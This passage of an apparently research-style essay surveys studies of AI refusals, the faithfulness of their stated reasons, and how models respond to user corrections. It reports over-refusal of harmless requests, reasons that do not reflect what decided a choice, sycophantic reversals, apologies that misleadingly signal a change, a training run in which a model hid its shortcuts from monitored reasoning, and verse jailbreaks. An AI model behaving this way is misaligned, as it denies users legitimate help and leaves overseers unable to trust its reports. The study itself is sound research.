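| What the training examples contained | Harmless questions answered (two sets) | Harmful requests answered (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
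| Reason, then stock refusal | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66%, 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only, naming the act requested | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

When the stock refusal came first, the model turned down most of the harmless questions, including how to blow up a balloon. Without the stock refusal, it gave cheerful instructions for the balloon and still warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous.

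Kim and Kim think that the model learns to connect the stock phrase with alarming words, whatever they mean in context. To test this, they added the phrase only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% when no example contained the phrase. When they chose other words, the model still answered at least 88% of the shooting questions. But the effect was not always limited to the chosen word. The share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose.

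The repetition itself also seems to do harm. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless questions in the two sets, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the share answered to 55% on both sets, still less than with reasons alone.

The most successful reasons named the act. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". If the AI has misread a user, she would also find the specific reason easier to answer, because she can reply that she isn't counterfeiting anything. A model that learns from specific reasons will also misread fewer people.

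Training Llama on specific reasons alone made it answer about 31 to 41 more of every hundred harmless questions, but also 2 or 3 more of every hundred harmful requests. The rise in harmful answers was larger for Mistral-7B, another of the four models, which went from answering 1% and 0% of the harmful requests to 6% and 8%. Whether such a rise is acceptable depends on what people are asking for, since a few extra answers about cheating on a test would matter much less than a few about making weapons.

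If a model gives only a reason, the user may also not realize that it is refusing. Nobody would misunderstand the warning about blowing up a house, but the nurse might read a general warning about overdoses as the start of an answer. Putting the refusal after the reason avoids this problem and kept about two thirds of the improvement on both sets of harmless questions. This order conflicts with the advice to state an objection first, but a user is unlikely to miss the second sentence of a two-sentence reply.

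Current models rarely give their reason first. In Li and colleagues' study, only about 3% of refusals began with an explanation specific to the request, and the rest opened with the refusal itself or something more general. The wording of a reply doesn't reveal how a developer trained the model, and the largest models may be less sensitive to stock phrases than the small ones Kim and Kim used. But developers could easily try putting the reason first. Kim and Kim also put two sample refusals in the prompt of an untrained Llama model, and it answered 81% of one set of harmless questions when the samples gave only reasons, compared with 52% when they also contained a stock refusal.

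## Whether the stated reason is what decides the objection

A specific reason helps the nurse only if it is related to why the AI refused. If the AI refused because she used the word "lethal", explaining her job won't help, while a colleague who asks about "the upper limit" will get an answer right away.

The views described so far depend to different degrees on whether an AI's stated reason is what decides its objection. People who want an AI to give grounds that users can check often assume that a user who refutes the ground has dealt with the objection. If models decide first and find a reason afterwards, refuting it may change nothing. This problem is most serious for the view that an AI should give specific reasons for refusals. It matters less for a plain claim or a question, because neither is presented as an account of how the AI decided.

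### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons models give for rejecting an option. When a model said the option's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given short profiles of six films and asked which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, saying that its profile "does not mention the director's death." Rastogi then asked the original question again under five conditions, each in a fresh conversation.

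| Sentence added | Profile it was added to | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| An irrelevant one about Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| An irrelevant one about Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

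The first condition confirms that the model repeats its choice when nothing changes. The football sentence tests whether any edit to the rejected profile would have changed that choice, and *The Subterraneans* tests whether the model favors any film whose profile includes the fact. In this example, the answer changed only when the missing fact was added to the rejected film's profile, and the model cited the new sentence as its reason. The sentence was false, because Rastogi had taken it from another film's profile, but the model had objected only that the profile didn't mention a death.

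Most questions gave less clear results. Rastogi separately added the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence to the rejected option's profile. This table counts the questions on which only one of the two made the model switch to that option.

| Models and number of options | Only the missing fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
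| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, and the p-values use the Holm correction to account for the 12 comparisons Rastogi made. The first result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But those 25 and 7 switches come from about 380 questions, so the missing fact produced only about 5 more switches per hundred questions than the irrelevant sentence did. The stated reason may still have mattered when the model didn't switch, because a model that rejected a film for lack of a date could reject it again because the date was too early.

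The effect did not replicate on the second set of models. Rastogi can't tell whether the effect was absent or the sample was too small to detect it, and all three of those models were related to Qwen, a Chinese model family. The number of significant results also depended on the scoring program. An early version sometimes recorded a model as choosing the option it had just rejected, and would have produced six significant results across the study instead of four.

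The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. With six options, the irrelevant sentence moved the model to the edited option in 36 cases only when it was in the rejected profile, and in 9 cases only when it was in the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned (odds ratio 4.00, corrected p = 0.0008). Even an irrelevant edit to the profile the model had named made the model more likely to choose it. One possible explanation is that models tend to name their second choice as the one they rejected, and a smaller change is enough to make them switch to a second choice. A user who sees an AI change its answer after a correction therefore can't be sure that the content of the correction caused the change.

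In about 32% of their specific complaints, the models said the profile lacked a fact that it actually contained. The rate was almost the same whether a model volunteered the complaint or Rastogi asked for it. A user could refute such a complaint by pointing to the sentence that states the fact. The complaint may still have been faithful if the model overlooked that sentence and made its decision because it thought the fact was missing.

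Rastogi left out the cases in which the model had rejected the right answer (19% of those attempted), which most resemble a mistaken objection. In the film example, *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question, so the added sentence led the model to a worse answer. All the models were also small ones whose weights anyone can download. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

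### Other tests of faithfulness

Most research on faithfulness has studied the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the best-known early demonstrations, from 2023. Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options, and found that this could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with filler to see whether the answer changed, because if it stayed the same, the reasoning had probably not produced it.

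Newer models that developers have trained to reason at length do better on some of these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment, using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research that found models still frequently relied on hints they didn't mention. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that it can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer. An AI probably needs its reasoning to trace an error through several files, but not to refuse a request because it contains an alarming word.

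Tests with hints also become less informative as models stop falling for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the observer should be able to guess its diagnosis for a younger patient. Their measure is:

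*Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

If observers correctly predict 70% of the model's answers without its explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, with five models as observers. The gains in the observers' predictions ranged from 11% to 37%. Models explained themselves slightly better than other models could explain them, which suggests that they have some access to how they decide. But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly.

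The gain was highest for diagnosing diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 let it go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A user who argued about whether action is worse than inaction would not have been addressing what decided GPT-5.2's choice.

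This is discouraging, because models justify most refusals on ethical grounds. But Mayne and colleagues didn't test refusals, and choosing between two groups of pedestrians is an unusual ethical decision.

### What sets off a refusal

Research on the causes of refusals gives another reason to doubt that the stated reason decides the objection. Kim and Kim's small models learned to connect a stock refusal with particular words, whatever the words meant in context. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied what remains of a harmful training example after someone removes the openly harmful words. For instance, "Write a step-by-step guide to making a bomb" would leave something like "Write a step-by-step guide to making". It found that the harmless requests a model rejected were closer to such remainders, in the model's internal representations, than the ones it accepted. A model might therefore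 refuse a request for a guide to making soap because of its wording, but mention dangerous chemicals in the refusal. The user could then answer the point about chemicals without addressing what caused the refusal.

Style can also change a decision when the possible harm stays the same. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), which measures how strongly individual words push a model toward refusing, cites a study of 25 leading models in which harmful requests written in verse succeeded at up to 18 times the rate of those in prose. When a model refuses the prose version, the stated reason is presumably harm. Harm may well be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it if the same request succeeds as a poem.

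### Training models to give better-looking reasons

Developers could try to solve this by training models to give reasons that people find more acceptable, but an accident at Google suggests that this could backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's work, was also applied to its written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

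The run was small and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence about them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, and warns that the resulting reasoning text can make intentional misbehavior look unintentional.

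Suppose users dislike refusals that sound suspicious of them, so a company penalizes the model for expressing suspicion. The model might become less suspicious, or it might refuse the same people and give a different reason. In the second case, the nurse would get a more pleasant explanation but have less chance of correcting the mistake. Google's result concerns reasoning about shortcuts, so applying it to explanations written for users is an inference, but the incentive is similar.

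A safer approach is to reward a model for giving reasons that predict what it does. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that answered "no" to a question because the user had expressed that opinion, but didn't mention the opinion in its reasoning. After training, it argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user, and then answered "no". The answer was no better, but an observer could now tell that the model would say "yes" if the user hadn't given an opinion. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes a related check, which is to change the factors that a model called decisive and see whether it behaves as its reasoning implies. A model trained this way might tell the nurse that it refused because of the word "lethal", which would be a poor reason but one she could act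 on.

### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

An objection about the world can be useful even if the stated reason had no part in producing it. Suppose the AI reviewer flagged line 12 because the function resembled faulty code in its training data, and only then came up with the empty list as a reason. `average([])` still crashes. If the programmer finds that no caller can pass an empty list, she can ignore the comment whether or not the AI agrees.

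If the reason is unfaithful, something else in the function may have prompted the comment, and she could fix the empty list but leave the other fault in place. This is plausible, since the models that Saunders and colleagues studied seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe. But she is still better off than she was before the comment.

When an AI explains a refusal, it is explaining its own decision. If a nurse asks what dose of a drug is lethal, the AI might refuse and say that someone could use the answer to hurt themselves. The nurse can't dispute that, because it is true. She needs to know whether the AI would answer if that concern didn't apply, and she can learn this from the stated reason only if it is what decided the refusal.

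Many objections contain both a claim about the world and a decision. AI reviews of scientific papers, for example, combine criticisms with a score. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 60 recent papers, with and without planted errors. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. Yet the errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between the scores from two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

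A reviewer could repeat a wrong number in its summary without noticing the error, so quoting a number isn't quite the same as objecting to it. But another part of the study supports the same conclusion. Papers scored between 26.9 and 27.5 with a fresh AI reviewer after an automatic check had removed every planted error. Papers revised without the check still contained about three errors each and scored 27.0. Correcting a wrong number that an AI reviewer pointed out improves the paper, but the author shouldn't expect a better score.

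Scores sometimes rise after revision. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score of low-scoring human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29 after revisions guided by AI reviews, and that of AI-written papers rose from 5.37 to 5.80. The human-written papers, at least, had been chosen for their low scores, so some of their improvement could have come from chance variation between reviews.

A score can also influence the reasons given for it. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had Llama and Falcon models review 98 health research papers with and without seeing human experts' scores. The experts' score contained no new facts about a paper, but when it led a model to raise its own score from one that had been too low, the review also tended to describe more strengths and fewer weaknesses. The models rarely just copied the experts' score, so it seems to have shaped the whole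 review. An author who answered each weakness in such a review might be responding to points the model had chosen to fit a score.

The same comment can therefore be enough for one person and not for another, depending on whether they can overrule the AI. An editor who makes the final decision can check each criticism and ignore the score. An author whose paper an AI has automatically rejected needs to know what would change the verdict. A programmer who can override an AI reviewer needs only a fault she can check, but if the reviewer can block her change, she also needs to know what would make it lift the block.

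A factual dispute can also lead to a refusal. If a chatbot won't summarize the capture of Maduro because it thinks the event never happened, the user can check the fact in a minute in a newspaper. But showing the chatbot that it is wrong will get her the summary only if the refusal depends on that fact. The important question is whether she needs the AI to change its decision, and she may need that even when its stated reason is a factual claim she can check herself.

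### A test on current models

Researchers could extend Rastogi's method to the refusals of current leading models. They would collect harmless requests that a model refuses, record the reason it gives, and compare three edits to each request. For the nurse's question, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | Example | What a reversal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stated concern, keep the alarming word | Ask for the lethal dose of a drug that no longer exists anywhere | The stated reason affects the decision |
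| Keep the concern, remove the word | Ask how much of the sedative nobody could survive | The word affects the decision |
| Change something irrelevant | Mention that it is raining | Any edit can change the answer |

Each version would need many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently from run to run. If removing the concern reversed refusals much more often than the other two edits, the nurse would have good reason to respond to the reason the AI gave her. If removing the word reversed the most refusals, a detailed reason would mostly mislead her, and the developer should fix the refusal before improving its explanation.

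For AI reviews that come with a verdict, the researchers could take two copies of a paper or program, correct the fault the AI named in one and an equally serious fault it hadn't named in the other, then compare the new verdicts. They should include cases where the original objection was wrong, which Rastogi left out.

Mayne and colleagues' measure could supplement this by showing whether a refusal's stated reason helps people predict which similar requests the model will also refuse. Both people and models should make the predictions, as they did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). A gain near the 43% for diabetes would strengthen the case for detailed reasons in refusals. If the gain were closer to the 6% for moral dilemmas, a way to appeal to a person would help a wrongly refused user more.

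## Whether the AI changes its objection for good corrections only

Suppose an AI has told the nurse its real reason for refusing, and she has a good answer to it. The explanation is wasted unless the AI then reconsiders. But the AI shouldn't reconsider just because she is annoyed, since an objection that any complaint could remove wouldn't help people who are wrong.

### Saying what would change the objection

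Some philosophers and AI researchers think an objection should come with a statement of what would defeat it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described such statements in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners or he has become an American citizen. Toulmin called the "unless" clause the conditions of rebuttal, the circumstances in which the usual rule about birthplace doesn't apply. A listener who knows Harry's parents learns from the clause that their nationality matters. Similarly, the programmer learns from the AI reviewer's "unless callers never pass an empty list" that it matters whether callers ever pass one.

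Researchers on contestable AI similarly want people to be able to challenge decisions that software makes about them. Regulations and codes of AI ethics already call for this, but *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues that existing systems mostly neglect it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws on administrative law and proposes giving people enough information to "meaningfully challenge" a decision, and an effective way to appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics asked for explanations that people could use to find grounds for a challenge.

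*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) adds that people who challenge a decision need a justification as well as an explanation, because they have to show that the decision was inappropriate. An AI that tells the nurse the word "lethal" set off its refusal has only explained it. To try to justify the refusal, the AI could tell her that someone could use the figure to hurt themselves, and she could then argue that this doesn't apply to a question about safety margins.

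Most of the Australian submissions were written with a post-decision appeal process in mind. With a chatbot, the user usually appeals in the next message, and the same chatbot decides the appeal. So a chatbot that states what would change its answer is predicting its own behavior, and a user can test the prediction by supplying the missing fact.

### Moving for evidence, holding under pressure

The best-known early experiments tested only whether models kept their answers when challenged. In 2024, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17% (cited in Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that other researchers traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones.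 It adds that models respond quite differently when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, so the wording of a test matters.

A reversal can also be an improvement. According to *PARROT* (2025), the 2025 benchmark SycEval reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026) checked another benchmark's method on scenarios where the user had a valid correction, and found that 14 of the 25 reversals the method counted were correct updates. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge without any information can help a model find its own mistake, if the model has room to reason before answering.

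Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured both sides of the standard. They asked ten models multiple-choice questions, then had a simulated user suggest a wrong option when the model was right and the right option when it was wrong. Their score is:

*Selectivity = wrong answers corrected after a right suggestion (%) − right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion (%)*

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) |
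|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Readers need both columns to compare the models, just as they need both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates for people. GPT-4o mini would rank first if the test measured only resistance, although it ignored about two thirds of the right suggestions, while a test of openness alone would favor SmolLM3-3B because it accepted every suggestion. The models are old or small, and the suggestions came without reasons, so a model could judge them only by what it already knew.

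Whether an AI accepts a valid correction can depend on how the user presents the evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a note supporting the right answer after they had answered wrongly. The models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when the note was presented as a reference. When "I think" preceded the same words, the rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower. A programmer correcting an objection may therefore do better to paste the relevant line of code than to describe it, even if her description is accurate.

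Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept good corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained one Llama model to keep its correct answers on a fact-checking task, the rate at which it gave in to pressure fell by about 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it accepted good evidence fell by about 50. Training for both aims at once helped, but for every model the aims still conflicted on at least one of the four datasets.

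*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a user's rebuttal more readily when it contained more reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. Models can also fail to act on a good correction. In *DERELAB* (2026), several models correctly labeled new information as weakening a conclusion, then endorsed the conclusion anyway. A user would see something like "that's a fair point" followed by the original objection.

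### When the user removes one ground of several

A good correction may refute the reason the AI gave for its objection but leave another reason standing. Suppose the programmer shows that no caller passes an empty list. The AI should withdraw that point, but line 12 may also fail when one of the scores is missing. If it does, the AI would be wrong to drop its objection entirely, even though the programmer's correction is true.

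Many models seem to do this. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. Candidate B had priority, so the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the priority. In half the cases B also had the highest score and was still the right choice, but in the other half the right choice was now another candidate.

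All ten models had been right before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change and 46.7% when it should stay the same. Having the models write out brief reasoning first raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped much less, by an average of about 3 percentage points across four tasks.

The largest of these models was Qwen3-32B, so leading models may do better. Still, the result is a reason for an AI to list each ground for its objection separately. The programmer can then answer the point about empty lists and see that the point about missing scores is still unresolved.

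### When a refused user explains her purpose

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reconsider a refusal or an evasive answer when the user explains an innocent purpose. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that look harmful but have harmless purposes, adapted from an earlier human-checked dataset. In one, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media turns out to be taking a marketing course.

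The researchers built 5,970 simulated conversations from these requests and tested 14 models. Each conversation had between 4 and 12 turns, counting both sides. In two thirds of them, the user clarified at least once, by explaining the purpose, asking again in a way that reflected the purpose, or moving to a related harmless topic. In the rest, the user only complained, reworded the request, or wrote something like "I see, okay". The researchers set the order of these moves and had Gemini 3 Flash write the messages. Human raters found 82% of the sampled messages natural.

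To measure how much help a model gave, the researchers drew up a checklist for each request, with an average of 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed. They compiled it from several models' answers to the innocent version of the request and removed anything that could enable harm. Another model then checked the replies against the list:

*Help given = items covered in at least one reply ÷ all items on the checklist*

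| Situation | All 14 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply to the bare request | 10.5–37.6% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 30.6% |
| One reply, purpose stated at once | 25.1–72.1% | 63.2% | 45.9% | 70.7% |
| Conversation without clarification | 15.3–49.6% | 42.8% | 28.5% | 49.6% |
| Conversation with clarification | 37.0–75.2% | 65.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| Difference made by clarification (derived) | 17.3–37.2 points | 22.6 points | 21.4 points | 25.6 points |

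The second row shows that the models already had much of the information but left it out because they misread the user. The last row matters most for corrections. A model that writes several replies will cover more of the checklist even if it learns nothing, so comparing the end of a conversation with its first reply exaggerates the effect of clarifying. GPT-5.4 gained 34.0 points over a conversation with clarification, but it also gained 11.4 points without any. About two thirds of its gain therefore came from information and one third from extra turns.

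For the same reason, the paper slightly overstates the importance of its finding that 13 of the 14 models gave more help after clarification than when they knew the purpose from the start. It counts all the help given across an average of four replies in the first case, but only one reply in the second.

Explaining the purpose was associated with the most help, 16.4 points above the model's average turn, compared with 14.9 for asking again with the purpose in view and 8.6 for moving to a related topic. After a complaint or a reworded request, models gave 7.1 points less help than average. The nurse will therefore probably get more help by writing that she looks after sedated patients and needs to know the margin for error than by asking "Why won't you help me?"

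Models gave the least help after messages such as "I see, okay" or "Hmm, let me think". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become suspicious of users who pause. A simpler explanation is that those messages don't ask for anything.

Clarification also had a downside. GPT-5.2 rated each reply's harmfulness on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

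| Model | First reply harmful | Any reply harmful, with clarification | Rise in average score, without clarification | Rise in average score, with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A conversation gets the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations have more chances to go wrong. Most of the rise in Qwen's average score appeared even when the user clarified nothing, which suggests that Qwen yielded to persistence as well as to reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost as much from clarification as Qwen did, but its harmful replies increased far less. A model can evidently respond to an explanation and remain cautious, although Haiku also gave less help overall.

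The simulated users were telling the truth, but the models could not verify this, so someone with bad aims could type the same sentence about a marketing course and receive the same replies. The rise in harmful replies therefore roughly measures what a liar would gain.

CarryOnBench also doesn't test whether a specific refusal helps people write a clarification, because its simulated users had their purpose ready regardless of the refusal's wording. The results do show that models respond to a clarification.

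### Apologies and referrals in place of an answer

A user can tell whether a correction has worked only if the AI's reply makes it clear. Alnasser and colleagues studied how 14 models replied when a simulated user challenged their answers on subjects such as health, law and history. The challenges, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this", contained no new facts. The researchers combined challenges at three levels of force with 210 questions, which produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. A model labeled each reply on four layers.

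| Layer | What it records | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the AI kept its original claim | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Authority | Whether the AI relied on itself, referred the user elsewhere or deferred to the user | Relied on itself 75.0% |
| Social strategy | Whether the AI validated the user, stayed neutral or resisted | Validated 85.1%, resisted 2.3% |
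| Support | What the AI offered in defense of its position | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0% |

The typical reply therefore sounded agreeable but did not change the substance of the original answer. On questions of fact, this was usually right. Two AI judges rated about 96% of the original factual answers as correct, and a manual check of 50 answers matched their ratings. Explanations and advice had no single right answer to check against. The 65% is approximate because human annotators often disagreed about whether a claim had been kept or softened.

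About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it 68% of the time, so an apology is only a weak sign that anything has changed. "You're right, I apologize" can mislead a user who was wrong into thinking they were right, even if the correct answer follows. A user who was right may stop arguing because they take the apology as a correction. For example, a programmer might read only the first line of such a reply and discover later that the AI reviewer is still blocking her change.

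Apologies also became more common as the challenges grew more forceful, from 22.5% after mild ones to 42.4% after strong ones. So the angriest users would be the most likely to receive this false sign of success. The researchers studied only the replies, so they don't know how many readers would have misunderstood them.

Models also referred people elsewhere, often to a professional. They did so in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of replies about legal advice, compared with 6% on questions of fact. Seeing a doctor is often good advice, and a user who tells an AI that it isn't qualified has more or less asked for a referral, but a referral is a poor answer to a specific correction. Suppose the nurse points out that the AI has confused two sedatives, and it tells her to consult a healthcare professional. She already is one, and she still doesn't know whether the AI has accepted her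 correction. It would help more if the AI told her whether it had confused the drugs and what it still couldn't confirm.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. None of the challenges contained evidence, so the study can't show which models would have dropped a claim in response to a good correction.

### Newer models

Newer and more capable models give way to users less often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) ran scripted conversations with about 60 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In one, a user who claims to teach mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54. The rank correlation between capability and giving way was −0.64 on the first set of conversations and −0.69 on the second.

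One exception was a conversation in which a user wants to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and asks the AI to "just be happy for me". All nine OpenAI models from 2026 withdrew their warnings both times Parikh ran the conversation, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the models that withdrew their warnings did so without endorsing the plan. Parikh notes that many readers may find this reasonable, but the user had supplied no fact that made the plan less risky.

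The newest models also usually confirm correct work on engineering problems when a student doubts it. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon did so 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 76.0%.

When current models give way, they often can't check the claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pushed a wrong answer for three turns on eight models with reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where many clues were needed to refute it. On these puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the problem and 3.5% when they could. The two models tested with maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, never gave in. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

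In these experiments the model was right not to change its mind, so a model that never did would get a perfect score. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also tested whether models accept good information. Claude Opus 5 followed a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 changed its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and it was also reluctant to change when doing so would have improved its answer. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic had a similar effect, making it less responsive to both users and credible sources. A company that tested only for resistance would choose Opus 5, and its users might then be unable to correct it even by citing a textbook.

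These tests of newer models mostly concern answers and advice, so they don't show whether the latest models respond better than GPT-5.4 did when a user explains her purpose after a refusal.

### Whether real users make such corrections

Many of these experiments used simulated users. Huang (2026) compared them with real ones in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* Huang took logs of ChatGPT conversations in which the AI had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and had several models write the user's next message.

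| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna pushed back as often when the AI agreed with the user as when it disagreed, and sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. It reacted mainly to whether the AI was right. The larger Claude models responded to disagreement much as real users did, but pushed back far more often than those users.

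Huang's result doesn't undermine the main comparison in CarryOnBench, because its researchers decided in advance when each user would clarify and used a model only for the wording. But it does limit how far the scores apply to ordinary use. After a challenge, only 5.7% of real users who replied told the AI that it had misread them, compared with 21.2% of Luna's simulated users (and about half of Luna's messages of this kind were really insistence in other words). CarryOnBench therefore measures how much a model changes its response if the user explains, which real users may seldom do. People may explain more often after a refusal than in the disputes Huang studied, which didn't focus on refusals.

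Real users' pushback was also a weak sign that the AI was wrong. They pushed back on 23.8% of challenges that an AI judge labeled incorrect and 19.3% of those it labeled correct. Suppose that 30 of every 100 objections are wrong, as with Ana's reviewer. At those rates, users would push back on about 7 wrong objections and 14 right ones, so an objection they pushed back on would have about a 35% chance of being wrong, up from 30%. With a second judge's labels for a smaller sample, the figure would be about 45%. The AI therefore has reason to recheck its work when a user disagrees, but not to give in unless it finds a mistake.

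Programmers push back more often than Huang's users did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, with more than 229,000 developer messages. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in about another 4.5%. The researchers sorted the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. A failure report resembles the failing test that makes an objection easy to check, except that the developer supplies it and the AI can run the code to confirm it.

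The developers chose to share their sessions publicly, so they may not be typical. They were also mostly correcting the agent's work rather than its objections to theirs. Still, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which left much of the burden of correction on the user.

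## What programmers do with objections from AI code reviewers

Code review is the best natural test of whether people can correct an AI's objections, because the AI criticizes a programmer's work and the programmer decides what to do about it. The AI attaches each comment to particular lines of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The programmer can reply under the comment, and the project's history shows whether the code changed afterwards, whereas there is no such record when a nurse gives up on a chatbot.

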